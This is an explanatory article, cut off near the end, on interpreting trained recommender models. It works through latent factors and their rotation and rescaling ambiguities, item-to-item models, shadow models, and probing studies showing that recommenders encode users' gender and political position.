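# Interpreting the learned model of a recommender system: what it has encoded, and what that can show

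## What does a recommender learn, and what is there to interpret?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, films, songs or products, for a particular user, who usually has not asked for anything specific. Recommender systems choose the posts in Instagram and TikTok feeds, the videos in YouTube's sidebar, the films in Netflix's rows and the products Amazon suggests. For most of these systems, the platform logs what people clicked, watched, liked or bought, and fits a mathematical model to the log to predict what a given person will do with a given item.

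Fitting a recommender produces a very large set of numbers. Nobody assigned a meaning to any of them, and prediction doesn't require one. But people often want to know more than whether the predictions are accurate. For example, they may want to know whether a system has learned its users' age or politics, and whether it uses them to rank items. Post-hoc interpretation is the attempt to answer such questions by describing the trained model in terms people understand.

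### From billions of items to one screen

No large platform has time to score every item for every user at every visit. Google's course on recommendation systems splits the job into candidate generation, scoring and re-ranking. Candidate generation, also called retrieval, narrows the items quickly and roughly; on YouTube it reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. A slower, more precise model then scores the remaining items. Re-ranking applies the operator's other constraints, such as removing items the user has explicitly disliked or moving newer ones up.

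Instagram's Explore page follows the same outline but has more stages. Meta (2023) described a retrieval stage, two rounds of ranking and a final reranking. In the ranking rounds, a light model goes through thousands of candidates, and a heavy model then scores the best 100. Meta's engineers train the light model to predict which items the heavy model will place near the top, so it learns about people only indirectly, through the heavy model's output.

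"The learned model" is a simplification, because a large recommender contains many models. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) describes a registry the company built to track its production models after their number made it hard to hold them all to a minimum standard. Anyone who interprets a recommender of this size is interpreting one model at one stage. If retrieval never fetched a post, studying the ranker will not reveal why the post did not appear.

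### How the model learns

Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, separate explicit feedback, such as star ratings, from implicit feedback, such as purchases and browsing. Platforms have far more implicit feedback. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record on more than half a million videos.

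Implicit feedback is also harder to interpret. A user who did not click on a post may have disliked it or may never have seen it. People also pay more attention to posts near the top of a feed, so the log partly reflects the platform's own earlier ordering. Google's *Scoring*, another page of the course, suggests correcting for this by scoring every candidate as if it were in the top position.

A recommender learns from the log by repeating the same steps for each recorded case. The model makes a prediction, and a loss function turns the gap between the prediction and the record into a single number, larger for worse predictions. The training procedure then shifts the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Meta can retrain Explore's ranking networks every hour as new data arrives, so an interpretation of one of these networks describes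 only the version that was examined.

Nothing in this loop explicitly represents taste, genre or age. The resulting model also doesn't predict individual behavior especially well. According to the 2023 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the chance that a user engages with a recommended post is under 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The parameters hold regularities that help with prediction across very many people, but they don't give a complete description of any one person.

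### Embeddings and the dot product

An embedding is the list of numbers by which a model represents a user or an item. Each position in the list is a latent factor, a dimension that the training procedure learned from data and that no person defined. The simplest way to get a score from two embeddings is the dot product: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. With p for the user's embedding and q for the item's, and two factors,

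score = p · q = (p₁ × q₁) + (p₂ × q₂)

Koren and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up user called Gus and a map of films. One axis of the map runs from female-oriented to male-oriented, and the other from serious to escapist. The score predicts how far Gus's rating of a film will be above or below the film's average. Suppose Gus is at (1.0, 1.0), towards the male-oriented and escapist ends.

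| Film | Embedding | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dumb and Dumber* | (0.6, 0.9) | 0.6 + 0.9 | 1.5 |
| *Braveheart* | (0.9, −0.8) | 0.9 − 0.8 | 0.1 |
| *The Color Purple* | (−0.9, −0.8) | −0.9 − 0.8 | −1.7 |

On these numbers Gus should love *Dumb and Dumber*, rate *Braveheart* about average and dislike *The Color Purple*.

Matrix factorization is a method for finding such embeddings from the ratings alone. Picture a table with a row for every user and a column for every film, with nearly all cells empty. The method looks for embeddings whose dot products reproduce the filled cells. It does so by minimising, over all known ratings r,

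(r − p · q)² + λ(‖p‖² + ‖q‖²)

where the left-hand part is the squared error and the right-hand part penalises large numbers, so that the model does not fit accidents in the data. Say that Gus in fact rates *Braveheart* a full point above its average. The model predicted 0.1, so the error is 0.9. With a step size of 0.1, and the penalty left out, the film moves to (0.99, −0.71) and Gus to about (1.08, 0.93). The new score is about 0.41, which is closer. The training procedure repeats this for every rating, many times over. (The full model also learns plain offsets. If the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* runs 0.5 above that and Joe is a critical viewer who rates 0.3 below it, the prediction starts at 3.9 before any latent factor comes in.) Koren and colleagues could name the axes of their map because they drew it by hand. The factors that come out of training carry no names, and some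 of them, they allow, may be "completely uninterpretable".

A transformer recommender uses the order of the items in a user's history. Transformers are neural networks that first succeeded in machine translation, and *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation* (Kang and McAuley, 2018) adapted them to user histories in a model called SASRec. SASRec replaces each item in the history with its embedding and adds a second vector that marks the item's position. A self-attention layer then compares the items and computes, at each position, a weighted average over the items up to that point, with the largest weights on the most relevant items. A small network transforms the result, and further layers repeat the process. The vector at the last position represents the user at that moment, and its dot product with an item's embedding is the item's score. *When Transformers Meet Recommenders* (2025) still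 uses SASRec to capture patterns of behaviour, alongside a large language model.

The two methods differ in whether they store a representation of each user that one can interpret. Matrix factorization stores a list of numbers for Gus, which one can look up. SASRec instead computes his vector from his history each time. When Kang and McAuley added a stored user embedding to SASRec, performance did not improve.

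### The value model

A social media platform does not predict one action but several, and a post that people are likely to click is not always one they are likely to share. Something has to turn these predictions into one order. That is the job of the value model, a formula that is usually a weighted sum:

score(user, item) = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The sum covers every action the platform has chosen to count. In Meta's version for Explore, the probabilities of a click and of a like add to the score, and the probability that the user will ask to "see less" subtracts from it. In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) cite a leaked TikTok formula of the same form, which also counts expected playing time. X's published ranking system also ends in a weighted sum. Milli and colleagues report that employees generally choose the weights using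 A/B tests (trials of two versions on live users), surveys and their own judgement.

Changing the weights can reverse a ranking without changing the learned model. Suppose the model gives post A a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, and gives post B 4% and 3%. If both actions have a weight of 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07, so A ranks higher. If the weight on comments rises to 5, B ranks higher, with 0.19 to A's 0.15. Facebook made a similar change when it introduced emoji reactions and gave each of them five times the weight of a thumbs-up. Milli and colleagues cite internal evidence linking the high weight on the angry reaction to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content.

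### Four things that people call "the algorithm"

Much confusion about recommenders comes from using one word for the objective, the learned model, the value-model weights and the rankings.

The objective is what people decided the system should pursue. YouTube, for example, optimised for clicks until 2012 and then for expected watch time. Stray, Halevy and colleagues argue in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) that designers cannot avoid such choices, because no purely bottom-up procedure settles the trade-offs for them. The learned model is the set of trained parameters and the function they define, which takes a user and an item and outputs predictions. The value-model weights determine how much each predicted action counts. They are separate from the parameters of a neural network, which engineers also call "weights". The rankings are what users see, and they depend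 on all of these, as well as on the re-ranking rules, the available posts and the user's recent activity.

Anyone with access to the right documents can read the objective and the weights, because people wrote them in terms that people use. A weight of 5 on comments, for example, means that a comment counts five times as much as an action with a weight of 1. The effects of these choices are harder to foresee, and Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, note that even system designers are often unsure what values their metrics represent. The learned model is harder to read, since full access to it yields a long list of unlabelled numbers. Observing the rankings does not reveal what those numbers mean, because many different models could have produced the same rankings.

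Facebook's history shows how the need for interpretation arose. In 2010, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the company ordered its feed with EdgeRank, a formula that engineers wrote by hand. It combined a score for the user's closeness to the poster, a weight for the type of item (photos above text, for example) and the item's age. Anyone who wanted to know whether Facebook favoured photos could look up the weight for photos. Machine learning then replaced EdgeRank. A newer system may favour photos for one user and events for another, but that preference is somewhere in its parameters rather than in any line of the formula.

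### Encoded, used, explanatory

Interpretive claims about those parameters vary in strength. The weakest is that the model has encoded a trait, meaning that someone can recover the trait from the model's numbers. A stronger claim is that the model uses the trait, meaning that changing the trait's representation changes the ranking. A still stronger claim is that the trait explains why a particular user, on a particular occasion, saw one item ranked above another.

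A recommender can encode a user's age without using it to rank films. Suppose we add a third number to every embedding, and for users it tracks age, with 1.0 for older people such as Gus and −1.0 for younger ones. If every film has a 0 in that place, anyone with the embeddings can read off Gus's age, but his scores are the same as before. If every film has 0.5 there, all of Gus's scores rise by 0.5, but the order of the films still does not change.

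If we now give *The Color Purple* a 2.0 in the third place and the other two films a 0, its score for Gus rises from −1.7 to 0.3, and it overtakes *Braveheart*. Setting Gus's third number to 0 moves it back to last. A deliberate change like this to the model's internal numbers is called an intervention, and this one shows that the model uses age. But age does not explain why *Dumb and Dumber* ranks above *Braveheart*, because it adds nothing to either film's score.

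Disputes about real systems tend to confuse these claims. Some years ago, many Netflix users complained that the service seemed to choose thumbnail pictures by race. Black users, for instance, saw a film advertised with two minor characters who were Black. Netflix replied that it does not ask its users for their race. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out that the complaint and the reply are compatible, since a model can reconstruct something close to race from viewing history without anyone intending it. The complaint was about use, but Netflix's reply was about inputs and left open whether the model had encoded race. The thumbnails alone could not show whether the model had encoded race or used it.

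An explanation can be judged by its faithfulness, which is how well it matches what the model computes. The sentence "Gus saw *The Color Purple* above *Braveheart* because older viewers like it" is faithful if the film has a 2.0 in the third place. If a model put the film in the same position for some other reason, the sentence would be unfaithful but sound just as sensible. It would then be only a plausible rationale, which makes the recommendation seem reasonable to the user but need not describe how the model produced it. Platforms have some incentive to settle for plausible rationales, because Netflix and Spotify found that recommendations are more persuasive when they come with a reason.

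The term is easily confused with "value-faithfulness", which Milli and colleagues use for how well an action such as a like indicates that the user really values the item. Value-faithfulness concerns people rather than explanations.

A faithful account of a post's position may also have to include something outside the learned model. Meta gives the example of a final reranking rule that keeps posts by the same author from following one another. If such a rule moved a post from second place to third, even an accurate description of the user's interests would not explain why it is third.

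## Can the hidden factors be read directly?

The simplest way to interpret a latent factor is to sort the items by it, look at both ends of the list and think of a name. The best-known example comes from the Netflix Prize. In 2006 Netflix released more than 100 million ratings of about 17,000 films and offered $1 million to the first team to beat its own system's accuracy by 10%. Koren and colleagues were leading the contest with matrix factorization when they published their 2009 article, which plots about thirty films by the first two learned factors.

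### Naming the axes

*Half Baked* and *Freddy vs. Jason* were on one side of the first factor, and *Sophie's Choice* and *Moonstruck* were on the other. Koren and colleagues described this axis as running from lowbrow comedy and horror for a male or adolescent audience to more serious films with strong female leads. *Punch-Drunk Love* was at the top of the second factor and *Armageddon* was at the bottom, so they described it as separating quirky independent films from formulaic mainstream ones. The corners also fit these descriptions. *Kill Bill*, which is both arty and violent, was in the corner where independent and lowbrow films meet, while *The Wizard of Oz* was in the middle of the plot.

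The plot is persuasive because the model learned only from ratings, with no information about genre, cast or story, yet anyone who knows the films can see that similar ones lie together. But the factors' names need more support than the grouping does. People chose them after seeing which films were at each end, and you can usually find something that a handful of films have in common. Koren and colleagues report no test of the names, such as asking someone to predict where a film missing from the plot would fall. They also named only two factors, though their largest models had 1,500. Even the grouping can change with more factors. *Annie Hall* and *Citizen Kane* are neighbours on the plot, but the third factor separates them.

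The name of the first axis in the Netflix plot also combines two qualities, a film's intended audience and its seriousness. The hand-drawn map from the same article, the one with Gus on it, gives each quality its own axis. We can't conclude from the ratings that the model had discovered a single dimension of taste where people would have expected two.

### Rotating the map

Suppose we turn the hand-drawn map by 45 degrees, moving users and films together. A point at (x, y) goes to ((x + y)/√2, (y − x)/√2).

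| | Old position | New position | Gus's score, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gus | (1.0, 1.0) | (1.41, 0) | |
| *Dumb and Dumber* | (0.6, 0.9) | (1.06, 0.21) | 1.5 |
| *Braveheart* | (0.9, −0.8) | (0.07, −1.20) | 0.1 |
| *The Color Purple* | (−0.9, −0.8) | (−1.20, 0.07) | −1.7 |

Every score stays the same, but the axes now need different names. The first runs from serious films for women to escapist films for men, which is close to how Koren and colleagues labelled their first Netflix factor. The second has serious films for men at one end and would have escapist films for women at the other. Gus, who had two tastes on the old axes, now has one strong taste and is neutral on the other axis.

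This works for any rotation and any number of factors. A rotation matrix R satisfies RᵀR = I, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it was. So

(Rp) · (Rq) = pᵀRᵀRq = pᵀq = p · q

Rotation doesn't change the length of a vector either, so the penalty λ(‖p‖² + ‖q‖²) stays the same. Every solution therefore has infinitely many rotations that score equally well on the training objective.

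Interventions on single factors have the same problem. If we set Gus's first number to 0 on the old axes, his scores for the three films become 0.9, −0.8 and −0.8. If we do it on the new axes, all three scores become 0. So whether the model "uses factor 1" depends on which axes we choose.

An analyst can fix the axes by adding a rule. A common one chooses the first axis to capture as much of the variation as possible, the second to capture as much of the rest as possible, and so on. This makes the plot reproducible, but the direction with the most variation may still be a blend of several traits. Another rule, independent component analysis, looks for axes whose values are as statistically independent as possible. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, report that it gives embeddings with few large entries, which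 makes each axis easier to interpret, though they studied embeddings in general rather than recommenders. Both rules come from the analyst, and the recommender would make the same recommendations without them.

Rotation doesn't remove the information about a trait. The line from female-oriented to male-oriented films is still in the rotated map, but it now runs diagonally, so later methods search for directions rather than inspecting the given axes. Probes look for a direction that predicts a known trait, while sparse autoencoders learn a large set of candidate directions. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter, 2026) applies sparse autoencoders to the problem of unnamed dimensions.

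### Rescaling and similarity

Rotation doesn't change distances or angles, so one could look at which items are close together instead of trying to name the axes. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

But there is a second way to change embeddings without changing any score. Suppose a user at (2, 1) has scores of 3 and 2 for items at (1, 1) and (1, 0). The cosine between the items is 0.71. If we multiply the second number of every item by 3 and divide the user's second number by 3, the user moves to (2, 1/3) and the items to (1, 3) and (1, 0). The scores are still 3 and 2, but the cosine drops to 0.32. If we instead multiply the items' second numbers by 0.1 and the user's by 10, the cosine rises above 0.99. The same two items can therefore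 look nearly identical or mostly unrelated while the recommendations stay the same.

Stark (2015), in *Top-N recommendations from expressive recommender systems*, states that if training has no penalty on large numbers, one can transform the item vectors by any invertible matrix and undo the effect in the user vectors. Rotation and rescaling are special cases.

Real training usually does include a penalty, and Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, worked out which penalties leave rescaling free. They studied linear models in which a user's embedding is the sum of learned vectors for the items the user has consumed. With X for the table of users and items, A for those learned vectors and B for the item embeddings, they compared two penalties:

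- on the product: λ‖ABᵀ‖²
- on each side separately: λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Any rescaling of A and B cancels out in the product ABᵀ, so the product penalty is the same for every scaling. The separate penalty changes with the scaling. In the small example above, the squares of all the numbers add up to 8 before the rescaling and about 15.1 after it, so minimizing the penalty would select the original. Matrix factorization as Koren and colleagues describe it uses the separate penalty, so its cosine similarities are unique. Its axes are still not unique, because both penalties allow any rotation. Steck and colleagues call these rotations irrelevant, which is correct for cosine similarity, but they are the main problem for anyone who wants to name the axes.

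Steck and colleagues show that when a model trained with the product penalty has as many factors as items, one permitted scaling makes the cosine between every pair of different items exactly zero, so each item is similar only to itself. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, so they knew which items belonged together. Three reasonable scalings of the same trained 50-factor model gave very different item similarities. The product penalty is still a reasonable choice, because in earlier experiments that Steck and colleagues cite, models trained with it predicted held-out data better than models trained with the separate penalty.

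A unique answer may still be wrong. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the scaling that the separate penalty selects gives the best similarities. Stark had already noted that two penalties can each determine the distances between users and still give different distances. Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep models, because different layers often have different penalties, but their proofs cover only linear models.

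In *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, Bouhsine (2026) accepts the result but blames the training objective rather than the measure. If every embedding must have length 1, and the objective suits that constraint, the embeddings can no longer be rescaled. Steck and colleagues also suggest training for cosine similarity directly, so they and Bouhsine disagree mostly about how strongly to warn against the measure. The constraint prevents the model from storing information in a vector's length. It also doesn't help with naming the hidden factors, because the vectors can still be rotated without changing their length.

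### Factors that cannot be negative

Non-negative matrix factorization requires every number in every embedding to be zero or more. Factors can then only add to a score, so a user can be read as a sum of parts. The requirement also rules out many rotations, because rotating the embeddings usually makes some numbers negative.

It doesn't rule out rescaling. Stark shows that without a penalty on size, rescaling can even change which factor seems to describe a user. For example, the first factor seems to describe a user at (1, 0.1). Dividing every user's first number by 10 and multiplying the second by 10, with the opposite changes for the items, moves this user to (0.1, 1). All the numbers are still positive and all the scores are the same, but now the second factor seems to describe the user.

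Stark's remedy is to normalize as well. In a normalized non-negative model each user's numbers add up to 1, and one can interpret them as a mixture of "stereotypes", or imaginary typical users. Each item has a number for every stereotype, the probability that this stereotype likes it. The prediction is then

P(user likes item) = Σ (user's share of stereotype × probability that the stereotype likes the item)

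Stark (2018), in *Expressive recommender systems through normalized nonnegative models*, fitted such models to a million ratings from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. He described each stereotype by calculating its average probability of liking the films in each genre, rather than by looking at a plot. With two stereotypes, one liked almost everything, while the other was harder to please but rated documentaries and film noir highly and disliked horror. When he added a third, the first two hardly changed, and the new one liked action, adventure, children's films and fantasy. This stability is some evidence that the stereotypes are not accidents of one fit.

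Stark claims that making his model interpretable does not make it less accurate, but his results are mixed. On the million ratings, its average error was 0.643 stars, against 0.668 for SVD++, a strong matrix factorization method. It did worse on root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large mistakes, scoring 0.920 against 0.851. He argues that average error is the better measure because even a good model of taste will sometimes be completely wrong about a film.

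Stark proves uniqueness only for a special case in which users supply exact probabilities instead of ratings, the number of stereotypes equals the number of possible ratings, and for each item and each rating some user is certain to give that rating. Real data are far from meeting these conditions. His fitting procedure also starts from random assignments and finds only a local optimum, so a different start may produce different stereotypes.

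### Models without hidden factors

Another response is to do without latent factors. A linear item-to-item model stores a weight for each ordered pair of items, and a user's score for an item is the sum of the weights leading to it from everything in the user's history. The best-known example is EASE, which Harald Steck introduced in *Embarrassingly Shallow Autoencoders for Sparse Data* (2019). Srisoparp and Ponnoprat (2026), in *Discovering Topics from Linear Autoencoders*, set out its formula. Let G be the table of how many users interacted with both items of each pair, and let P = (G + λI)⁻¹. The weight from item j to a different item i is

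Bⱼᵢ = −Pⱼᵢ / Pᵢᵢ

and the weight from an item to itself is zero. The formula has a single solution, so there is nothing to rotate or rescale, and the rows and columns already have names because they are items.

Reading the weights as similarities can be misleading. Suppose a service has 1,000 users, of whom 100 have seen a hit film. Of those 100, 60 have also seen its prequel, 60 its spin-off and 30 both. Nobody has seen the prequel or the spin-off without the hit. Without the penalty, the weights leading to the spin-off are 0.75 from the hit and −0.25 from the prequel. Half of the people who saw the prequel have also seen the spin-off, compared with 6% of all users, so the negative weight doesn't mean that prequel viewers tend to avoid the spin-off. It is negative because the model also accounts for the hit. Among people who saw the hit, 50% of those who saw the prequel also saw the spin-off,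 compared with 75% of those who skipped the prequel.

*Generalizing Linear Autoencoder Recommenders with Decoupled Expected Quadratic Loss* (2026) gives a better rule for interpreting the weights, citing *On interpretability of linear autoencoders* by Spišák, Bartyzal and colleagues (2024). A larger weight means a stronger relation, whatever its sign. That fits the prequel and the spin-off, which are clearly related. But a small weight doesn't show that two items are unrelated, because a weight measures what one item adds to the prediction once the rest of the history is taken into account. If 36 people had seen both films instead of 30, the weight between them would be zero, even though the prequel's viewers would be ten times as likely as the average user to have seen the spin-off.

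Item-to-item models also lack the summary of taste that made latent factors attractive. Netflix's 17,000 films would need almost 289 million weights, and a person can check any one of them but can't take in the whole table. SLIM, an older item-to-item model, adds a penalty that sets many weights to zero, but the remaining weights still don't describe anyone's taste. According to *It's Enough* (2023), earlier work found that this penalty has little effect on the recommendations.

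Srisoparp and Ponnoprat try to recover a summary by extracting topics, or weighted groups of items, from the table of weights. They meet the rotation problem again. Under their assumptions, which include a data model with a fixed number of topics, the weights determine the space that the topics span, but many different sets of topics span the same space. They get a unique set by requiring the topics to be non-negative and each to have an "anchor", an item that belongs to that topic and no other. A horror topic, for example, would need at least one film that doesn't appeal to fans of anything else. They report better topics than dedicated topic models produced on six public datasets, but the uniqueness of the topics still depends on the catalogue having such anchors.

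### Borrowing names from a film database

One can also keep the original factors and translate them into attributes that people have already named. Datta, Kovaleva and colleagues (2017) did this in *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering*, using a matrix factorization model trained on 20 million MovieLens ratings. They collected attributes such as genres and directors from IMDB and from TV Tropes, a site that catalogues storytelling conventions. For each latent factor, they trained a small model, usually a decision tree, to predict a film's value on that factor from its attributes. They then replaced the films' original factor values with the predicted ones and left the users' factor values unchanged. The result, which they call a shadow model, predicts ratings from named attributes.

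To explain one prediction, the method replaces one attribute of the film with a value drawn at random from other films, holds the rest fixed and measures the average change in the predicted rating. A user might learn that *Star Trek* ranked highly because it is science fiction and has keywords about action in space. This avoids most of the difficulty with rotation because the named attributes are used to explain the predicted rating, not to label an axis.

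The method describes the recommender only indirectly. The recommender never had access to genres or keywords, so an explanation such as "because it is science fiction" describes the shadow model, and describes the original only as far as the two agree. Datta and colleagues measured how closely the shadow models matched the recommender's ratings and its factors. One shadow model was best at both, but among the rest, the one that best matched the ratings was not the one that best matched the factors. A shadow model can therefore imitate the output well without being the closest match to the recommender's factors.

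Datta and colleagues had no user study, so they tested the explanations on simulated users with known preferences. They scored from 0 to 1 how well the explanations matched those preferences and, for comparison, how well they matched partly randomized ones. With three kinds of user, the explanations scored 0.75 against the true preferences and 0.51 against the partly randomized ones. With ten kinds, the scores were only slightly apart, at 0.22 and 0.19. When they built a factorization by hand that encoded the preferences exactly, the method recovered the preferences perfectly, so some of the error came from the recommender.

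The vocabulary is limited to what the databases contain. Suppose one factor tracks films that people put on while doing housework. No database lists that attribute, so the shadow model would either miss the factor or attribute it to something correlated with it, such as romantic comedy. Datta and colleagues removed films with little or no metadata before training and testing the explanations, and they suggest that a deployed system should tell users when a film has too little metadata for an explanation.

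## How can one test whether a model has encoded a given trait?

The usual way to test whether a model has encoded a trait, such as gender or political position, is to train a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a known trait from the model's internal numbers. Probing starts with a chosen trait, whereas to name a latent factor, one starts with the numbers and looks for a description that fits them.

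### How a probe works

An analyst first needs users whose trait is known, for example because they stated their gender when they signed up. The analyst then freezes the recommender's parameters, trains the probe on the embeddings of some of these users, and tests it on the rest. Because the recommender is frozen, the probe can succeed only by using information already in the embeddings.

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in a user's embedding p by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

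w · p + b

The probe predicts one gender if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. The weights w form a direction in the embedding space. If the embeddings are rotated, this direction rotates with them, so rotation is not a problem here.

Ganhör, Penz and colleagues (2022), in *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*, tested whether a recommender called MultVAE had encoded its users' gender. MultVAE is an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a user's history into a short vector, and its decoder tries to rebuild the history from that vector. The model recommends items that the decoder scores highly but the user has not yet consumed. Ganhör and colleagues trained MultVAE on MovieLens data from 6,040 users and on music listening records from 19,972 people, using only the histories as input. They then froze the model and trained a small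 neural network to predict each user's gender from the vector.

On the film data, this network correctly identified the gender of 69% of users. Always answering "man" would have been right more often, since about 72% of the users were men, but it would have been wrong about every woman. Ganhör and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, which averages the network's success rate on men and its success rate on women. Always answering "man" scores 50% on this measure, while the network scored 71% on films and 72% on music. The model had encoded something about gender from behaviour alone, although far from perfectly.

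### Chance and control labels

A probe can also succeed by chance, particularly when each user's embedding has many numbers. Suppose we have 8,000 users with 256 numbers each, and we shuffle the trait labels among the users so that they have no real relation to the embeddings. The direction that correlates best with the shuffled labels will still have a correlation of about √(256/8,000) ≈ 0.18, because there are so many directions to choose from. The correlation with the real labels has to be well above that to be evidence that the model has encoded the trait. A large neural network can fit almost any labels, including shuffled ones, which is one reason to keep probes small and to test them on new users.

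Beattie, Lin and colleagues at Spotify (2023) added comparisons with random vectors in *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias in Latent Factor Recommendation*. They tried several ways of finding a gender direction in a production-level podcast recommender. For one of them, they paired men and women at random and took the direction along which the differences within the pairs varied most. Men and women differed significantly along this direction, but the users' embeddings were no more related to it than random vectors were, so they rejected it. Two random people differ in many ways besides gender, and the direction presumably reflected some of those other differences. Its cosine with the other gender directions was never above 0.11.

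These controls don't separate a trait from others that correlate with it. If the women in the data watch more romances than the men, a probe can predict gender from a taste for romance. Comparing the probe with one trained on shuffled gender labels won't reveal this, because shuffling also destroys the labels' relation to romance. One can partly check for it by probing for the correlated traits too and comparing the directions the probes find.

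### Concept activation vectors

The same method works for items. A concept activation vector, or CAV, is the direction that a linear probe finds for a concept such as "violent". An item's dot product with the CAV measures how strongly the model has encoded the item as violent. The technique comes from image recognition, where one can use it to test whether an animal classifier has learned to represent stripes.

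*Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems* (Göpfert, Haig and colleagues, 2022) applied CAVs to film recommenders, using the tags that MovieLens users attach to films. If a user tagged some films "violent", those are the positive examples, and the films that the same user gave only other tags are the negative ones. The recommender learned from ratings, without access to the tags.

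People disagree about words like "violent". Suppose Ann and Ben have both tagged *Kill Bill*, *Braveheart* and *Dumb and Dumber*. Ann called only *Kill Bill* violent, while Ben called both *Kill Bill* and *Braveheart* violent. An ordinary classifier then has contradictory labels for *Braveheart*. But Ann and Ben may agree on which films are more violent and differ only on how much violence a film needs to earn the tag. Göpfert and colleagues therefore also trained CAVs on pairs of films from one user at a time. Ann's tags put *Kill Bill* above the other two films, and Ben's put *Kill Bill* and *Braveheart* above *Dumb and Dumber*, so there is no contradiction. With i for the film that the user called violent, j for the one that the user did not, and v for the CAV, the loss for each pair is

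log(1 + exp(−v · (qᵢ − qⱼ)))

which is small when film i lies further along v than film j.

Göpfert and colleagues tested 164 common tags. The pairwise CAVs put 80% of the test pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by guessing. The ordinary classifier got 73% of the tags right. The researchers see the difference as a hint that people use tags subjectively, but the hint is weak because the two percentages measure different things.

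A CAV can also predict tags well but measure the quality behind them less accurately. In a simulation where Göpfert and colleagues knew every item's true attributes, pairwise CAVs ordered 97% of the test pairs correctly, but the rank correlation between their scores and the true attribute was only 0.67.

Some words have more than one sense. One person may use "funny" for slapstick and another for dry political satire, and a single CAV would mix the two senses. Göpfert and colleagues therefore learned different senses for different users. Another limitation is that a direction in the final embedding implies that each user wants either as much violence as possible or as little as possible. To allow for people who like moderately violent films, they also looked for CAVs in the earlier layers of a neural recommender, which raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 80% to 82%.

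Göpfert and colleagues expect a model to learn an attribute if the attribute helps predict the preferences of many different users. They conclude that an attribute is of limited use for expressing preferences if their method finds no CAV for it. This follows only if the method finds every attribute the model has learned, but it can miss one that has too few examples. Users had applied more than 28,000 of the 30,745 tags in the data to fewer than ten films each.

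### Gender in a podcast recommender

Beattie and colleagues trained the podcast model once with gender among its inputs and once without, and probed both versions using equal numbers of women and men. A linear probe identified users' gender 99% of the time when gender was an input and about 82% of the time when it was not. Leaving out the label therefore did not remove the trait. But the model still had other information about users, so the 82% accuracy may not come from listening data alone.

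They also tried to predict each user's gender from the average of the vectors for their top three podcasts. The predictions were correct 83% of the time, whether or not the model had used gender as an input. However, men and women listen to different podcasts, so a classifier given only the podcasts' names might do nearly as well. The result may therefore reflect these listening habits as much as what the model has encoded.

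A more informative test applied the user probe to podcasts. Even without gender as an input, it labelled 91% of sports podcasts "male" and 89% of true crime podcasts "female", in line with their audiences. So users and podcasts vary along a shared direction. The labels were less reliable for individual podcasts, since the probe labelled as "female" 70% of podcasts with a slight male majority.

These tests measure only what a model has encoded. Beattie and colleagues examined only the stage that generates candidates and did not measure whether men and women received different final rankings.

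### Political position

In *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?*, Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026) trained their own recommender so that they could inspect all of it. The model, a non-negative matrix factorization with 12 factors, learned to recommend websites from the links that nearly 40,000 French Twitter users had shared. It was given no information about anyone's politics. The researchers took the users' left–right positions from earlier estimates, which were based on the members of parliament each user followed.

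For each factor, the researchers measured how far users' average value differs from the overall average along the left–right scale. Two factors stood out, at 0.94 and 0.59 standard deviations. No factor scored above 0.16 for age or 0.14 for gender. As a check, the researchers looked at where the model had placed news sites whose politics were known from a separate dataset. Left-wing sites stood out on one of the two factors, and right-wing and "identitarian" sites on the other.

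The model thus represented left and right separately rather than as two ends of one scale, probably because its factors can only add to a score. The low figures for age and gender are less conclusive because Faverjon and colleagues examined one factor at a time, which would miss a trait spread thinly over several.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users*, studied a recommender in public use, without access to the model. In France, 682 volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded which accounts X suggested they follow. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then used published descriptions of X's architecture to fit embeddings of 256 numbers that best reproduced those suggestions and the follower network. The reconstruction is only approximate. It scored an account that X had suggested to a user higher than one X had not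 suggested about 70% of the time.

They searched this reconstruction for the direction that correlated best with each trait. The correlation was 0.89 for left–right position, 0.56 for age and 0.38 for gender, and no direction correlated as strongly in 10,000 shuffles of the labels. The left–right direction was nearly at right angles to those for age and gender, but people can still fall in a similar order along two directions at right angles. Users' positions along the left–right direction correlated at 0.40 with their positions along the popularity direction, although the two directions were not significantly aligned.

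The 0.89 may partly reflect overlap in the data, because the political labels come from who follows which politicians and the reconstruction also used 4.4 million follower links. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti acknowledge that the follower network largely shaped their embeddings, but argue that X's recommender also uses follower links, along with much more, so it could learn at least as much. The study by Faverjon and colleagues avoids this overlap, because its recommender learned from shared links while its labels came from follows. Together, the two studies make it likely that X's model encodes political position, but neither directly measures how strongly.

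### Encoded but not used, and the reverse

A successful probe shows that the model has encoded a trait, but not that it uses the trait. As with Gus's age, a third number for each user could separate men from women perfectly without affecting any ranking if every film had a 0 in that place.

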